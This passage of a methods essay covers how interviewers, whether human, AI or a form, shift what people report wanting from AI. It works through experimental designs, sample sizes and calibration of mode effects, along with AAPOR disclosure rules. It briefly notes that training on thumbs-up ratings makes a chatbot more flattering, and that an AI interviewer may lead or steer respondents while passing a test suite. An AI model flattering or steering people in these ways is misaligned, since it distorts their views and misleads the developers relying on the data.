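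But a choice between two actual replies can be more informative than a considered statement, as the participant who accepted the ".edu" address showed. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete replies is sometimes a more direct task than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They think even a choice that varies with context can be weak but real evidence of a preference. If a person picks the warm reply in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a mild preference for warmth.

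The disagreement depends on what the data should represent. If a developer wants to know what people already prefer, any change the interview causes is an error. But some change is the purpose of the interview if the developer wants the views people would hold after thinking, and the test is then whether people still stand behind their new views. That test is hard to apply fairly, because someone persuaded by a one-sided story will also stand behind the new view, at least for a while, and an interviewer can lead people to a conclusion while seeming to them like a good listener.

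A man might give a thumbs-up whenever a chatbot praises his business plan, yet say in an interview that he wants honest criticism. The thumbs-up may reflect only a moment's pleasure, and the interview may have reminded him that he can't afford to lose his savings. Or he may have asked for criticism because it sounds mature, and would soon give up on a chatbot that provided it. Training on his ratings will make the chatbot more flattering, while training on the interview will make it blunter. Neither record shows which chatbot he would be glad, a year later, to have used.

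## How to measure and correct the effect of the interviewer

No published study seems to have used a human interviewer, an AI interviewer and a form to ask comparable groups of people what they want from AI. An AI company could run that experiment fairly cheaply, since it already has the users and the AI interviewer. The company would find it harder to work out which feature of the interviewer had changed the answers, and which answers were closer to the truth.

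### Separating the interviewer, the label and the reader

The invitation should say that people may be interviewed by a person or an AI, or may fill in a form, and the company should assign them at random only after they have agreed to all three. Otherwise people who dislike talking to an AI would be missing only from the AI group. Some will still leave once they learn which one they got, so asking everyone a few questions before assignment would help show whether the people who left each group had different views. Wuttke and colleagues lost participants to mistyped ID numbers in the German study of migration, so they recommend passing the number automatically in the link.

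Everyone would get the same main questions, but a person and an AI will probe differently. The company could therefore give half of each group fixed follow-ups, such as "Can you give an example?", which a form can also include. In the human and AI groups, the interviewer would choose the follow-ups for the other half. Comparing the two halves would show how much the interviewer's own probing adds.

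Even in the experiment by Guven and colleagues, participants knew which kind of interviewer they had. To separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of what the interviewer writes, researchers have to vary the two independently, as in the California experiment with the animated interviewer.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The same AI, described as an AI or as a person | What people believe about the interviewer |
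| An AI and a person, both described as an AI | What the interviewer actually writes |
| The same AI, with outside researchers or company staff reading the answers | The audience |
| An AI and a form with the same fixed questions | Having something that replies |

The AI would also have to delay its replies, because a human interviewer takes much longer to type a question and participants would otherwise recognize the AI by its speed.

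The first two comparisons involve deceiving people. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) tells researchers in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) not to mislead participants unnecessarily. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues on an AAPOR task force, is a little more permissive. It accepts that researchers may sometimes wait until a debriefing to reveal the AI, if the risks are minimal and telling people earlier would spoil the study. But someone who confided in an AI they thought was a person may reasonably feel wronged.

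The company could instead vary the odds, truthfully telling one group that nine in ten of them will get an AI and another that nine in ten will get a person. Both groups would include people who talked to the AI, but with different expectations. This test is weaker because the stated odds differ by 80 percentage points instead of 100, so an effect of 5 points would show up as about 4. Only a tenth of the second group would talk to the AI, which also makes the comparison less precise.

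The company can't lie about who will read the answers either. AAPOR forbids false claims about a study's sponsor or purpose, although researchers may withhold details that could bias the answers. The company would have to make both descriptions of the audience true. For instance, it could send half of the transcripts only to university researchers, who would report totals back to the company, and the other half to its product staff. It could likewise vary whether the answers will be used to train a model.

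### Outcomes that can stand in for accuracy

Record checks and list experiments work for facts such as grades or violence, but values need substitutes.

Later choices are probably the best of these. A month after the interview, the company could offer everyone a setting that makes its assistant blunter, and check which interviewer had collected the answers that best predicted who would switch it on. This test would miss an interviewer that led everyone to overstate their wish for bluntness by the same amount, because the differences between people's answers would stay the same. Researchers should therefore also compare how many people said they wanted the setting with how many used it. Choices can also misrepresent what people want, since many people never change a default, and someone can sincerely want criticism and still avoid it after a bad day.

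Researchers can use usage logs to check what people say they do, such as how often they talk to an AI late at night. The logs contain little about needs that the product doesn't meet, and nothing about whether someone spent the time they saved with their family. Researchers need permission to link the logs to the answers, and should ask for it after the interview. If they ask before, people will know their answers can be checked and may answer more accurately than usual. The people who refuse may also be those whose answers match their logs least well.

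Repeating the question after some weeks shows whether an answer lasts. A changed answer suggests that the person had no settled view or answered carelessly the first time, though people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Repetition won't detect a flattering account that someone gives both times. Researchers should assign the mode of the second interview at random too. If everyone answers on a form the second time, the people who started on a form will probably look more consistent because the format is the same.

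Researchers could also send people their own transcripts and ask whether they still stand by what they said. This makes people the judges of their own answers, which seems right for values, but people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer attributes to them. To measure that tendency, researchers could mix in a few statements from other participants, after warning everyone that some of the statements aren't theirs. If people endorsed 90 percent of their own statements and 70 percent of other people's, most of the endorsement would be weak evidence of accuracy. The remaining 20 points might also partly reflect people recognising their own words.

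Later choices and repeated answers would be more convincing together than either would be alone. A flattering self-image can lead someone to give the same answer for years, but it is less likely to make them keep using a setting they dislike.

### How many people the experiment needs

The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two percentages is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

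Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of the two groups that give a particular answer. The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Suppose 50 percent of people tell a form they want a warmer AI, and 55 percent tell an AI interviewer the same. Detecting this 5-point gap takes 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05², or about 1,560 people per group, and nearly 4,700 for all three groups. With 20 people per group, about the size of the experiment by Guven and colleagues, researchers could detect only a gap of about 38 points, such as 50 versus 88 percent. They would miss almost any plausible effect on what people say they value.

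Studies need even more people to test whether one factor changes the effect of another. For example, the AI label might matter more when company staff will read the answers. If the label's effect differed by 5 points between this audience and another, researchers would need about 3,140 people in each of four groups to detect the difference.

Human interviewers add another complication, because each one influences their own respondents in a similar way. Yu, Elliott and Raghunathan (2024), in *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys*, cite older studies in which differences between interviewers accounted for 0.5 to 10 percent of the variation in face-to-face answers, and for less than 2 percent in centralised telephone surveys. This share, ρ, multiplies the number of people needed by:

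1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of interviews each interviewer does. With 52 interviews each and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is about 2, so the human group needs around 3,150 people and 60 interviewers. At 15 minutes per interview, each interviewer would work for 13 hours, which a large AI company could easily afford.

The AI group has the opposite problem, since everyone talks to the same interviewer. If that system tends to steer people towards family life, the whole group is affected, and adding more people won't reveal it. Rothschild and colleagues suggest treating each configuration of a model as a separate interviewer and measuring how much the answers depend on the configuration. The company should therefore test several models and prompts.

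### Subtracting the shift

Once researchers know how far a mode shifts answers, they can try to remove the shift. Tomova and colleagues call this calibration in their 2025 introduction to mode effects. Ideally, some participants answer in both modes. Researchers then estimate the shift for each kind of person, because it may vary, and subtract it from the full results.

In an invented example, a company's AI interviews 80,000 users and asks whether they want a warmer AI. The company also picks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users at random to answer the same question on a form. Half of them fill in the form a month before the interview, and the other half a month after it. Among the heavy users, 20 percent say yes to the AI and no on the form, and 10 percent do the reverse, so the AI raises the share who say yes by 10 points. Among the light users, 14 percent say yes only to the AI and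 10 percent say yes only on the form, so the AI raises the share by 4 points.

| | Heavy users | Light users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Said yes to the AI | 65% | 50% | 56% |
| Estimated shift | 10 points | 4 points | 6.4 points |
| Corrected figure | 55% | 46% | 49.6% |

If the company had subtracted the average shift of 6.4 points from everyone, heavy users would still seem 15 points keener on warmth than light users. Correcting each group separately reduces the gap to 9 points.

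The correction also brings in uncertainty from the small subsample. If a is the share who say yes only to the AI and b the share who say yes only on the form, the standard error of the shift is:

√{[a + b − (a − b)²] / n}

That gives 1.7 points for heavy users and 1.5 for light users. After weighting the two groups, the margin of error for all users is about 2.3 points either way, compared with 0.35 before the correction. Without the correction, the company would have announced that a clear majority wanted a warmer AI. The corrected estimate is between about 47 and 52 percent, so the company can't say whether a majority does.

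The form answers from the 2,000 people would have given the same 49.6 percent alone, with a margin of 2.2 points. The 80,000 interviews add nothing to this percentage because so many people answered differently in the two modes. They would add precision if fewer people did so, and they still contain reasons and examples that the form didn't collect. The company could also apply the same shift to later interviews that have no form for comparison, but it would have to assume, as Tomova and colleagues point out, that the shift is the same for the new participants. The correction also doesn't correct for selection, since people who don't use the product are still missing.

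Many surveys already let people answer in different modes, and researchers often use simpler corrections. One is to compare people only with others who answered in the same mode, but this can mislead when people choose their mode. Suppose that depression and heavy drinking each make people avoid an interviewer and pick the form. Many people who pick the form but aren't depressed will then have picked it because they drink heavily, so within that group the two problems look less closely linked than they are. Another method, with much the same weakness, treats answers from the less trusted mode as missing and fills them in using patterns from the preferred one. Calibration requires an estimate of how much the mode shifts answers, but no assumptions about why people chose a mode.

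### When subtraction does not work

Subtracting a shift makes sense if the interviewer changed what people said but not their views. If the conversation changed their views, their results on the form will depend on when they fill it in.

The invented company could check for this because half of its subsample used the form before the interview. Suppose the shift among heavy users was 16 points for those who answered the form first and 4 points for those who answered it afterwards. Then, for those interviewed first, most of the shift carried over into the form a month later, either because the interview had changed their minds or because they remembered their answers and wanted to be consistent. The 10-point average would describe neither group. Subtracting 16 points would recover roughly what people thought before anyone questioned them, but a developer who wants considered views would want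 to keep any change of mind the interview caused.

Calibration also needs one mode to serve as the standard, and the more private mode isn't always the right choice. Yu and colleagues analysed a 2021 experiment in Jordan that randomly assigned people to a face-to-face or a telephone interview. Face to face, 35.6 percent expressed trust in the government, compared with 53.3 percent by telephone. People also gave more favourable answers by telephone on the other five sensitive political questions. They suggest that the critical answers given face to face may be more honest, because Jordan is authoritarian. Perhaps people interviewed by telephone were less sure who might be listening.

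The margin of error for that gap would be about 4 points if based on the number of respondents, but closer to 9 if based on the 44 interviewers. Some of the variation between interviewers, though, arose because they worked in different areas. More data would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but wouldn't show whether trust in the government was nearer 36 or 53 percent.

For an interview about hopes for AI, there may be no better standard than the substitutes above. Researchers can still ask how large a shift would overturn a finding, as Tomova and colleagues recommend when calibration isn't possible. Claude rated 67 percent of the transcripts in Anthropic's study of its users as positive about AI, so the interviewer would have to have raised that figure by more than 17 points for the true share to be below half. That is about as large as the gap in Jordan and nearly twice the one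 in the British survey of job satisfaction, so it seems unlikely but not impossible. The ranking of people's wishes is easier to overturn. Better work led free time by 18.8 to 11.1 percent, and free time would have led if the follow-up questions had moved four more people in a hundred from the first category to the second.

### Neutral probes and public records

Good design can prevent some of the interviewer's effect. Rothschild and colleagues rate the risk of an AI interviewer as low if it only switches between text and voice, moderate if it rephrases or translates questions, and high if it writes new ones. Nearly all AI interviewers in studies of values write new questions. The task force advises researchers to read transcripts from a small launch to check whether the interviewer gives opinions, asks off-topic questions or keeps probing after someone says "don't know". It also suggests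 repeating test conversations during the study to see whether the interviewer's behaviour has changed.

Wuttke and colleagues had assistants pose as difficult respondents, for example by talking nonsense or trying to sabotage the interview, and used the results to refine their prompts. This catches obvious failures but could easily miss a politely worded leading question. Ivey and colleagues' test suite counts questions that suggest an answer, contain an assumption or steer the person. By that standard, Anthropic's follow-up "what does that free you up to actually do?" is arguably leading. None of the suite's measures covers candour or accuracy, so an interviewer could score well and still get flattering answers.

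Except in experiments on belief, researchers should tell people that an AI will interview them. Rothschild and colleagues recommend doing this in a clearly labelled part of the consent form and letting people opt out where possible.

AAPOR's rules on publication became stricter in 2026. Its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) asks researchers to publish the exact wording of their questions, the scripts for AI interviews and any instructions to chatbots. They must also say what the AI did and how humans checked it. The list doesn't include the version of the model that conducted the interviews. The task force puts the version, settings and dates of use in a second, voluntary tier, and urges journals to require them. It also puts prompts in that tier, and accepts a general description when researchers can't share the exact text. This is hard to reconcile with AAPOR's own rule that researchers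 publish their instructions to chatbots.

Researchers should also have to report the model version, because the same prompt can work well with one model and badly with the next, as Wuttke and colleagues found when they tried GPT-5. A model's name may not be enough to identify it. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) notes that a provider's name for a model may later refer to something different. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) therefore says researchers should report the exact version, the date of access and any changes they made to the model.

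Poor records can make an interviewer's influence impossible to check. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) had 66 people in Brazil talk to an AI interviewer through their own ChatGPT accounts. The researchers did not control which model asked the questions, and they collected AI-written summaries instead of full transcripts. Two summaries were about a different topic from the one on record. Nineteen participants complained of generic questions, but without transcripts nobody can check what the AI asked them or whether it led them towards an answer.

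Researchers can publish much of a study without exposing participants. Guven and colleagues kept their transcripts confidential but released the interview guide, the prompts, the code, and each coder's scores. They also ran the interviewer on a model that other researchers can download, so a later team could ask new people the same questions with the same interviewer. Companies with unreleased set-ups can't offer that, but they could let outside researchers run the interviewer on a random group of users and compare the answers with those from a form.
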